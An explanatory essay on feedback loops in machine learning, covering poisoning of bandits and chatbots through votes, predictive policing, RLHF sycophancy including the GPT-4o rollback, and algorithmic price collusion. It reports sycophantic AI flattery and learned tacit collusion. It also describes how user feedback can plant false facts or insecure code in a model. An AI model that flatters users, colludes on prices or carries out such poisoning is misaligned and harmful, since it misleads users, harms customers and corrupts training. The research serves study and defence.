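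In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours Tay was posting racist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day, as BBC's *Tay* reported, and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

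The public evidence that users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist is weak, although Tay is often described that way. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) reported that some of the offensive tweets came from users asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Other offensive tweets were Tay's own. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described an account that began by repeating users' remarks and ended up generating similar ones itself. Tay might have done this because Microsoft trained it on users' messages, but it might also have been drawing on earlier turns of the same conversation or on its original training data.

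Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw, so it's unclear whether users changed the underlying model. None of these accounts mentions a reward. Tay is good evidence that groups of users will quickly look for weaknesses in a public chatbot, but weak evidence about feedback poisoning.

### Redirecting a simple learner

Researchers have studied deliberate attacks most precisely on bandit learners, such as the news app. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sees each choice and its reward, and can alter the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker wants the learner to choose a poor option almost every time, but doesn't know in advance how good any option is.

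One attack steers a learner toward a poor option by changing the rewards it receives. The learner usually picks the option with the best average reward so far and sometimes picks at random. Whenever it tries a better option, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep the option's average below the poor option's. The learner then goes back to the poor option, whose rewards the attacker never has to change. In a simulation with two options, the learner chose the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

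The attack is cheap because this learner explores less and less. If the chance of a random choice in round t is 1/t, the expected number of random choices in T rounds is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ log T + 0.58

or about 10 in 10,000 rounds and 14 in a million. The attacker has to act only on the rounds when the learner tries something else, so the total corruption also grows only in proportion to log T.

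The news app is harder to attack in this respect because its coin flips never become rarer. Even after an attacker had made it favor politics, it would still show sports on 5% of visits. Those 50 showings in every thousand visits would earn about 10 clicks. To keep sports looking worse than politics, the attacker would have to hide more than five of those clicks, which isn't many, but they would have to keep doing it indefinitely.

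Another standard learner, UCB (short for "upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to the average reward of any option it has rarely tried. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) shows that an attacker can redirect UCB by changing rewards by a total amount that grows only with the square root of log T. But this attack requires a few very large changes, which are impossible when every reward is either a click or no click. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proves that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker needs total changes on the order of log T to defeat UCB.

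Few real attackers could rewrite other people's clicks, so *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add a limited number of fake but valid records, such as one-star reviews. Suppose a restaurant has 100 genuine reviews averaging 4.5 stars and a rival averages 3.5. Adding 46 fake one-star reviews lowers the first restaurant's average to 3.4. A recommendation app that relies on averages then sends diners to the rival, so the first restaurant gets few new reviews that could correct its average. The same thing happened in the earlier example, when the app stopped showing sports after an unlucky run of ten teenagers.

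Zeng and colleagues prove that such attacks can work on several standard learning algorithms even if fake records make up a vanishing share of the total. These algorithms treated every record as genuine, but a real platform would try to detect fake accounts.

### Defenses and their limits

Some bandit algorithms can tolerate limited corruption. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced one whose losses rise in proportion to the total corruption, even when that total is unknown. The paper also proves that losses must rise at least this fast for any algorithm that performs optimally on clean data. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) substantially improved on the original guarantee. But Zeng and colleagues point out that these defenses assume a weaker attacker, who must decide what to corrupt before seeing which option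 the learner has chosen.

Rangi and colleagues let the learner check the true values of some rewards. If it can check whenever it needs to, an average of about log T checks over T rounds restores normal performance against any attack, and no algorithm can do this with substantially fewer. If the number of checks has a fixed limit that is small compared with T, an attacker who can corrupt rewards without limit can prevent full recovery.

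It's also unclear what would count as a check in practice. A news site might be able to confirm that a click came from a real person, but not that the person wanted to read the story.

### Poisoning a chatbot with votes

An ordinary chatbot user has less control than most of these attackers. A user can write prompts and vote on the answers, but can't write the answers or see the other training data. *LLM Hypnosis*, an MIT study (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), tested whether prompts and votes alone can plant false information in a model.

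The researchers used two openly available models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards. In the main experiments, they trained a model on 2,000 examples of feedback, one-tenth from the simulated attacker and the rest ordinary feedback from a public dataset.

Given two answers to choose from, the model initially picked a false claim about an invented entity, such as an animal, 5% of the time. After training on the poisoned feedback, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. A model poisoned to write insecure code did so in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the attack.

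The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the standard dose, it still gave its original answers about invented entities and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the false information. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to strengthen a habit a model already has, such as writing insecure code, than to teach it a new fact. They also tried a second training method and called its results comparable, but the reported rates were only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers.

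The risk to commercial chatbots depends largely on whether an attack's success is determined by the share of feedback that is poisoned or by the number of poisoned examples. On a service with millions of users, no single user could cast a tenth of the votes, but one could easily cast a few hundred. In the financial news test, the number mattered more. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time. They did not test whether this holds with millions of ordinary examples.

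The researchers also built the feedback pipeline themselves, whereas a company might discard repetitive or suspicious votes, or give votes only a minor role in training, as Meta's character chatbot team did. Larger models may respond differently. But a real attacker could use many accounts and adjust the attack after each update, which a single round of training doesn't capture. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't evaluate commercial safeguards, and they have contacted major providers about the problem. A provider could measure the risk directly by planting a harmless made-up fact through ordinary accounts and checking whether its next test model repeats it.

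## How small biases grow

A learning system can go wrong without an attacker. It might start with a small error, perhaps from a week of unrepresentative data or a slightly biased reward. Each update then preserves, shrinks or enlarges that error.

### Loop gain

Suppose the news app shows sports more often than readers' interests justify, and call the excess x, in percentage points. Each update carries over some of the old excess, because the app's own choices produced many of the sports clicks in its log. A small flaw in the reward adds a little more each time. If t counts the updates, then

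x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u

where g is the loop gain and u is the constant push from the flaw. The video site's predictions followed the same rule, with u equal to 1. With a push of 2 points and no excess at the start, the excess grows like this:

| Loop gain | After 1 update | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 8.2 | 13.0 | settles at 20 |
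| 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | rises by 2 points per update |
| 1.1 | 2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | rises faster and faster |

When the gain g is between 0 and 1, a push of u makes the excess settle at u/(1 − g), so a gain of 0.9 turns a push of 2 points into an excess of 20. When g is above 1, the excess grows without limit. Rival pricing programs that each respond to the other's increases can push prices up in the same way.

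After five updates, gains of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 produce excesses of about 8, 10 and 12 points. Noise in the click data could easily hide these differences, but only the excess at a gain of 0.9 will level off. The gain also determines whether correcting the reward is enough to remove the excess. If engineers correct it, so that u becomes 0, an excess of 10 points falls below 1 within four updates at a gain of 0.5, but grows to 26 over ten updates at a gain of 1.1.

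### What damps a loop

The share of visits on which the app shows sports can't exceed 100%, and its growth slows before then because fewer visits are left to switch. This slowing, called *saturation*, means that a constant gain describes only early growth. Saturation always stops the growth eventually, but perhaps not until the app shows almost nothing except sports.

Fresh data from outside the loop can stop the growth sooner. Suppose a fifth of the app's training data came from an unbiased survey of randomly chosen readers. Each update would then pass on only 80% of both the excess and the push. A gain of 1.1 would become 0.88, and the excess would settle at about 13 points.

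A competing signal can also lower the gain. If the reward included a penalty for repeating topics, and the penalty removed 0.3 points for every point of excess, a gain of 1.1 would fall to 0.8 and the excess would settle at 10 points. An engineer who later weakened the penalty for an unrelated reason would raise the gain again, perhaps without realizing that the penalty had been limiting a bias.

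### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. The best-known program, PredPol, is based on models of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for that area. But officers find crimes where they patrol, so their patrols help produce the records used in the next forecast.

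*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighborhood, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that color.

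Even when the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either neighborhood, the department usually doesn't end up dividing patrols equally, as it should. In that case, if the urn starts with r red balls and b black ones, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a Beta(r, b) distribution, with average r/(r + b). Starting with one ball of each color makes every final share from 0% to 100% equally likely. Starting with 600 red and 400 black almost guarantees a final share within a few percentage points of 60%. On average the loop neither enlarges nor corrects the initial bias, so a department with long records skewed this way would keep sending about 60% of its patrols to A.

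If the true rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues prove that with a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the department eventually sends every patrol to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime, which was their goal, would send only about 52% to B. Each black ball produces new black balls 10% faster than each red ball produces red ones, and this advantage compounds.

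This shift can take a very long time, though. By a rough calculation from the average growth rates, an urn that started with 100 balls of each color would need about 14,000 more recorded crimes before B's share reached 60%. That would take a department more than 350 years at one visit a day, or about four years at a hundred visits a day.

The loop runs faster when crime rates are further apart and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated pairs of neighborhoods in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and giving each record a 1% chance of being discarded each day. When paired with the runner-up, the neighborhood with the most records should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share was heading toward 100% within the 1,000 simulated days.

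Residents' reports are an outside source of data, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and officers' discoveries equal weight, the error shrank, but their formula still puts the long-run share at about 60% instead of 56.7%. This large improvement assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere.

### Correcting the records

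Ensign and colleagues propose to correct this by discarding more of the crimes that officers find in heavily patrolled areas. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colors differ.

Suppose the crime rates are equal but A gets 900 of 1,000 visits. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits, they find 90 in A and 10 in B. The department keeps each crime from A with a probability of 10%, the share of patrols sent to B, and each crime from B with a probability of 90%. On average this leaves nine from each, so the recorded counts are equal, but it discards 82 records. The department could instead keep every crime and divide by the probability of a visit, as the news app did with its clicks. That gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B.

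The department applies the correction only to the incoming data, so the software doesn't need to change. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones were still noisy but fluctuated around the true rates.

But the method corrects only for how often officers visit. If they search people more aggressively in one neighborhood, they will find more crimes per visit there, and the difference will still look real in the corrected records. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if discoveries and reports don't follow the true crime rate.

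### Evidence from police departments

The study that first drew attention to this loop, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in 2016, was also a simulation. It did not involve actual predictions, according to The Markup (2021), because the researchers fed Oakland drug-crime data into PredPol's published algorithm themselves. In a later simulation, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues found that policing algorithms create biased loops even from completely random data, much as the urn does when the true rates are equal. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, found that predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than conventional hot-spot policing, but that its bias grew faster in most scenarios.

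The Markup and Gizmodo analyzed PredPol's crime predictions from across the United States (*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, 2021). They found that the software targeted neighborhoods where Black, Latino and low-income residents were more likely to live, while many whiter and wealthier areas went years without a single prediction. A runaway feedback loop would produce this pattern, but large and stable differences in reported crime could also produce it.

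*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, randomly chosen to be either an algorithm's or a human analyst's. The racial makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's target areas as inside the analysts', but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime in the algorithm's areas were about the same as in the analysts' in two divisions and lower in the third.

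The trial hardly tests the runaway loop, though. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car thefts, which depend much less on patrols than drug arrests do. The two kinds of map also alternated within the same divisions, so any bias that had built up in the records could have affected both. And comparing the algorithm with analysts doesn't show whether the analysts were fair. Brantingham and colleagues warn that there may be reason for pessimism about systems that learn from arrests or discretionary crimes.

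Some of this research also involves a conflict of interest. The Markup attributes the Los Angeles arrest research to PredPol's founders, and R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several researchers who evaluated the software favorably in a 2015 study had a financial stake in it. Researchers have therefore shown clearly how a runaway policing loop could occur, but not that one has occurred in a real city. Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* still describes the effects of these targeted patrols on crime and racial disparities in arrests as open questions.

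### How preference training multiplies a habit

Chatbots have a similar problem when training slightly favors one kind of answer. Developers usually train a chatbot to raise its reward but penalize it for moving away from a *reference model*, often the version it started from. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL

where KL is the divergence from the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by δ, then

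new odds = old odds × exp(δ/β)

Suppose a user makes a mistake, and the chatbot agrees 10% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If agreeing has a small reward advantage, with δ/β = 0.5, training multiplies its odds by about 1.65. The probability of agreeing rises to 15%. If the company then makes the new model the reference and trains again, the odds rise by the same factor each time:

| Rounds of training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
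|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreeing | 10% | 15% | 23% | 33% | 58% | 94% |

The loop gain is close to 1.65 while agreement is rare, but it falls as agreement becomes common, which is another example of saturation. If the company always kept the original model as the reference, the chance of agreement would stay at 15% however often it repeated the training. The example also assumes that the reward advantage never changes, but people might tire of a chatbot that agrees with everything.

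Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze one round of this process for models with many possible answers. They prove that under weak training pressure, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average. The shift is tiny if the model almost never agrees to begin with. In the two-answer example, a 0.1% chance of agreeing would rise only to about 0.16%.

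To see how often rewards favor agreement, researchers wrote prompts containing a user's false belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. So training that increases sycophancy on some prompts can still reduce it overall if the rewards favor correction on most prompts.

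Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a misconception will prefer answers that repeat it. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up buttons do collect ratings from the people who wrote the prompts.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false claim. In the two-answer example, a penalty of δ exactly cancels the advantage and leaves the chance of agreeing at 10%. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from rising. In practice, a company would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and the chatbot could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

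### Where sycophancy enters training

If sycophancy comes mainly from people's ratings, it should appear mostly when developers train models on human preferences. Studies from late 2026 have conflicting results on whether it does.

Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text, then teach it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and later give it preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage on three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

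Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with OLMo 3, one of the same models, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. When they objected to its correct answers to factual questions, for example by telling it to admit its mistake, it gave up 12% of those answers after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

The disagreement is partly about what the studies measured. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models and found two behaviors with different origins. After pretraining, models already gave weight to claims in a prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to an unreliable stranger's. They mostly did not abandon an answer because the user objected, but every model with later training did. This second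 behavior could appear during fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it increased at each stage.

Blank and colleagues also found that OLMo 3 became more likely to cave to objections because of how its preference data was built, not because people rewarded flattery. Much of the data paired answers from a large model, marked as better, with answers from a small one, marked as worse, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to cave. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model caving. Training still passed on the large model's tendency, and reversing the labels in this part of the data cut the rate of caving to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

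A feedback loop may also form when one generation of chatbots writes training data for the next and passes on its habits. In a study by Yang and colleagues, advanced models that had already undergone preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that some of the sycophancy they found might have come from that earlier training.

Human ratings do contain some bias toward agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured in three datasets how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts,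 and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators across five countries. This contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

The Meta researchers also watched a bias grow during training. They trained versions of a small model using an AI judge whose instructions either emphasized a value, such as supportiveness, or favored its opposite. After 10 training steps, the version trained to emphasize the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than the version trained to favor its opposite, and after 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points. The gap grew roughly linearly, not exponentially. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and when they chose values at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

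None of these studies repeatedly retrained a model on ratings from its own users. They show where sycophancy can enter a model, but they don't measure how much a feedback loop in a deployed system would amplify it.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user ratings helping to make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

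OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained GPT-4o with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of users, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

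The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests required for launch measured it. The company chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

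The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and added sycophancy tests to its release process.

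OpenAI was less certain about the cause. In its first statement, it attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account published on May 2, it gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not say how much of the effect came from the ratings, and it reported no test that removed one change at a time.

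Some independent evidence about memory comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that putting a short user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with no further training. They used invented users and test questions, so their results don't show how much memory contributed in April.

OpenAI's account also conflicts with later reporting. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, says the team responsible for the model's behavior had warned that it was too sycophantic. By that account, the version won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often, and managers approved it to improve engagement.

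If OpenAI's explanation is right, the update strengthened one signal and weakened another that had been holding it back. The A/B tests couldn't reliably catch the problem because they measured user approval, which the new reward was designed to increase. OpenAI reversed the update within days. This single update shows that one pass through the loop can produce a large change, but it doesn't show that sycophancy had been compounding over many updates.

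### Popular songs

Recommenders can amplify small early differences too. A music service that recommends songs in proportion to their past plays works like the urn model of policing. If two songs are equally good but one happens to get more plays early on, the service recommends it more often, and the extra plays then look like evidence of its quality.

In the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, more than 14,000 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers split the rest into eight groups and showed each person how often others in the same group had downloaded each song. Showing the counts made the most popular songs more dominant. It also made success less predictable, since different songs did well in different groups. Ranking songs by downloads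 strengthened both effects.

Quality still had some influence. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to those in between. The result is closer to the urn with residents' reports than to the one that sends every patrol to the same place, because listeners' own tastes brought outside information into the loop.

### Divisive posts

Ranking by engagement can favor hostile posts if people respond to them more. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and other researchers compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for several hundred users with the newest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger and 46% showed hostility toward the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose.

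Results from other platforms are more mixed. When the researchers working with Meta moved people to chronological feeds during the 2020 election, Facebook users saw less uncivil content, which fits the Twitter result. But people on both Facebook and Instagram saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the ranking algorithms had been reducing both. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used automated accounts to compare what real YouTube users watched with what they would have watched if they had followed only the recommendations. Following only the recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average, especially for people who had watched the most partisan videos.

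These studies compare what people see with and without an algorithm. This comparison doesn't show whether the algorithm changes people's attitudes or whether it promotes hostile posts more with each update. It might if angry posts get more clicks, the next model is trained on those clicks, and writers notice what succeeds. To measure the loop gain, a platform could train two copies of its ranking model for several updates, one on clicks from its own feed and the other on clicks from a randomly ordered feed, and check whether the gap between them widens.

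## What happens when several learners interact

A platform that tests two copies of its ranking model controls both copies but not its competitors' systems, which may also be learning. Each update to a competitor's system can change the responses that the platform records, even if the platform's users and policy stay the same.

### A target that moves

Suppose a rival news app serves the same teenagers. They click on 20% of sports stories when the other app is showing politics, but only 8% when both apps are showing sports. They click on 10% of politics stories regardless of what the other app shows. Both apps start by favoring politics and choose at random between the two topics on 10% of visits. Each finds that sports stories get clicks about 19% of the time, so both switch to favoring sports. The click rate for sports then falls to about 9%, below the 10% for politics, so both switch back,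 and the cycle repeats.

Each app's estimate was accurate until the other app updated. If the apps updated on alternate days, the first to update would switch to sports, the other would stay with politics, and neither would do better by changing.

Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, is proven to converge when a single learner acts in an environment with fixed rules. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, explain that the rules are no longer fixed when a learner's rivals also experiment or learn. The learners are then not guaranteed to settle, or to find their best policies. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term *accidental steering* for failures that several systems cause together because at least one of them doesn't anticipate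 the others' effects.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player A wins a dollar from B if the sides match, and B wins a dollar from A if they differ. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can do better by changing, so this is the game's *Nash equilibrium*.

Two learners may never settle there. Suppose both use *multiplicative weights*, a standard rule that gives heads and tails a weight each and chooses between them in proportion. After each round, a player multiplies each weight by exp(η × payoff). The payoff is what that side would earn on average against the opponent's current mix, and η (eta) sets the speed of learning. If B shows heads 60% of the time, heads earns A an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and tails earns −0.2. With η at 1 and A slightly off balance at the start, play develops like this:

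| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance of heads | 55% | 50% | 31% | 48% | 92% | 88% | 14% |
| B's chance of heads | 50% | 40% | 50% | 82% | 63% | 5% | 1% |

B responds to A's extra heads by showing more tails. A follows B toward tails, B moves to heads, and A follows again. The swings grow because each player is responding to a mix that the other is already abandoning. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it, measured in log odds, by about √(1 + η²), where η is the learning rate. This loop gain is above one for any constant η, so slower learning only delays the growth. The swings double about every 140 rounds when η is 0.1, compared with every two rounds when η is 1.

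*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proves that the multiplicative weights algorithm with a constant learning rate is chaotic in *zero-sum games*, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Tiny differences in the players' accumulated payoffs grow exponentially, so nobody can usefully predict their day-to-day behavior. The result extends to networks with any number of players. Yet each player's average behavior over many rounds approaches an approximate equilibrium, so a company that looked only at monthly averages could miss large daily swings.

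Competing sellers can both profit from higher prices, so they aren't playing a zero-sum game. Their learning can therefore settle on a stable price, but that price may not be good for customers.

### The $23 million book

Even without learning, two pricing programs can drive each other's prices up. In 2011 two Amazon sellers each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out their rules by watching the page, as Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each day therefore multiplied both prices by

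0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At this rate, prices double about every three days, and a copy listed at $135 would reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 in about 51 days. A smaller markup by bordeebook would have produced a slower spiral, as long as it was above 0.17%. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and added the markup to cover the cost of buying a copy if someone ordered one. The day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

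Both sellers appear to have followed fixed rules that ignored sales. The case shows how a loop gain above one works, but it provides little evidence about learning systems. A program that learned from its profits would have had an incentive to lower a price at which nobody was buying.

### Sellers that learn from their profits

Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that did learn this way. In each period, two sellers set their prices at the same time. Each unit costs 1 to produce. As the price gap widens, more customers choose the cheaper product, though some buy neither. The competitive price, at which neither seller could raise its current profit by changing only its own price, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.93.

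Under the demand formula, each seller earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. But if one seller cuts its price from the monopoly level of 1.93 to 1.65 while the other doesn't, it earns 0.41 and the other earns 0.19. Each seller therefore has an incentive to undercut the other, although both earn less if both do it.

A seller chooses among 15 prices and sees only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and the seller keeps an estimate of the long-term value of each price in each situation, or 3,375 estimates in all. After each period, it updates only the estimate for the price it just charged:

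new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

The 0.95 is the discount factor. In each period, the seller either charges the price with the highest estimate or picks a price at random. The probability of a random pick falls from 100% at the start to about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

Nobody told the two sellers to cooperate, and they could not communicate. In 1,000 runs with these settings, their average profit ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

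Economists usually define collusion as a scheme that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts, so high prices alone don't prove it. To test for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions it needs. Sellers with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered less, the profit figure dropped to 16%.

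They also forced one seller to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller typically responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to 1.54. Prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

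### Punishment or habit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. They found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut, but doubted that the response was a punishment. When they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, prices would have returned to the same final values or repeating cycle after any disturbance, because every possible combination of prices led back there.

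Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing, with prices returning to their long-run level from every starting point in 92% of their runs. In a run they examined closely, prices fell and then climbed back, which they interpreted as cooperation resuming after a phase of punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead see a habit that one pair of sellers has developed together and that doesn't depend on what disturbed it.

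Their strongest evidence is a calculation of the most profitable way to deviate from each seller's learned behavior, given how its rival would respond. A one-period price cut rarely raised profits, as in the original study, but the best longer plan raised them by an average of 17.5%. For five pairs trained with the original study's stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4%. The sellers hadn't found these plans because their experimentation had faded out, much as the news app stopped showing sports after an unlucky start.

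The October 2026 paper *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by Tran and Yu does conclude that such sellers punish price cuts. In its tests, the rival's price fell by 1.3 times the size of the forced cut, while a seller that only maximized its current profit would have lowered its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times that amount. But these tests also used one-period cuts, which everyone agrees are unprofitable. The dispute is about whether a response counts as enforcement if it deters simple cheating but not the most profitable way to cheat, and customers pay the high price either way.

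High prices can also come from a simple statistical mistake, such as when a program estimates demand from its own past prices and leaves out its competitor's. If two sellers use such programs and raise their prices together, each loses few customers, so its program underestimates how much customers care about price and raises the price again. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that simple systems that estimate demand and then choose the best price can end up setting prices above the competitive level without any learned threats.

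More complete feedback can correct such errors. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reviews a comparison of learners that remember no past prices. Those that saw what every available price would have earned reached competitive prices, while those that saw only the profit from the price they charged ended up charging more. A real seller can't observe the profit from a price it didn't charge, so it would need a good model of demand to get this benefit.

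### Time and realism

The simulated sellers learn slowly. With settings in the middle of the tested range, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about eight years if they change prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they change them daily. Calvano and colleagues respond that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation first.

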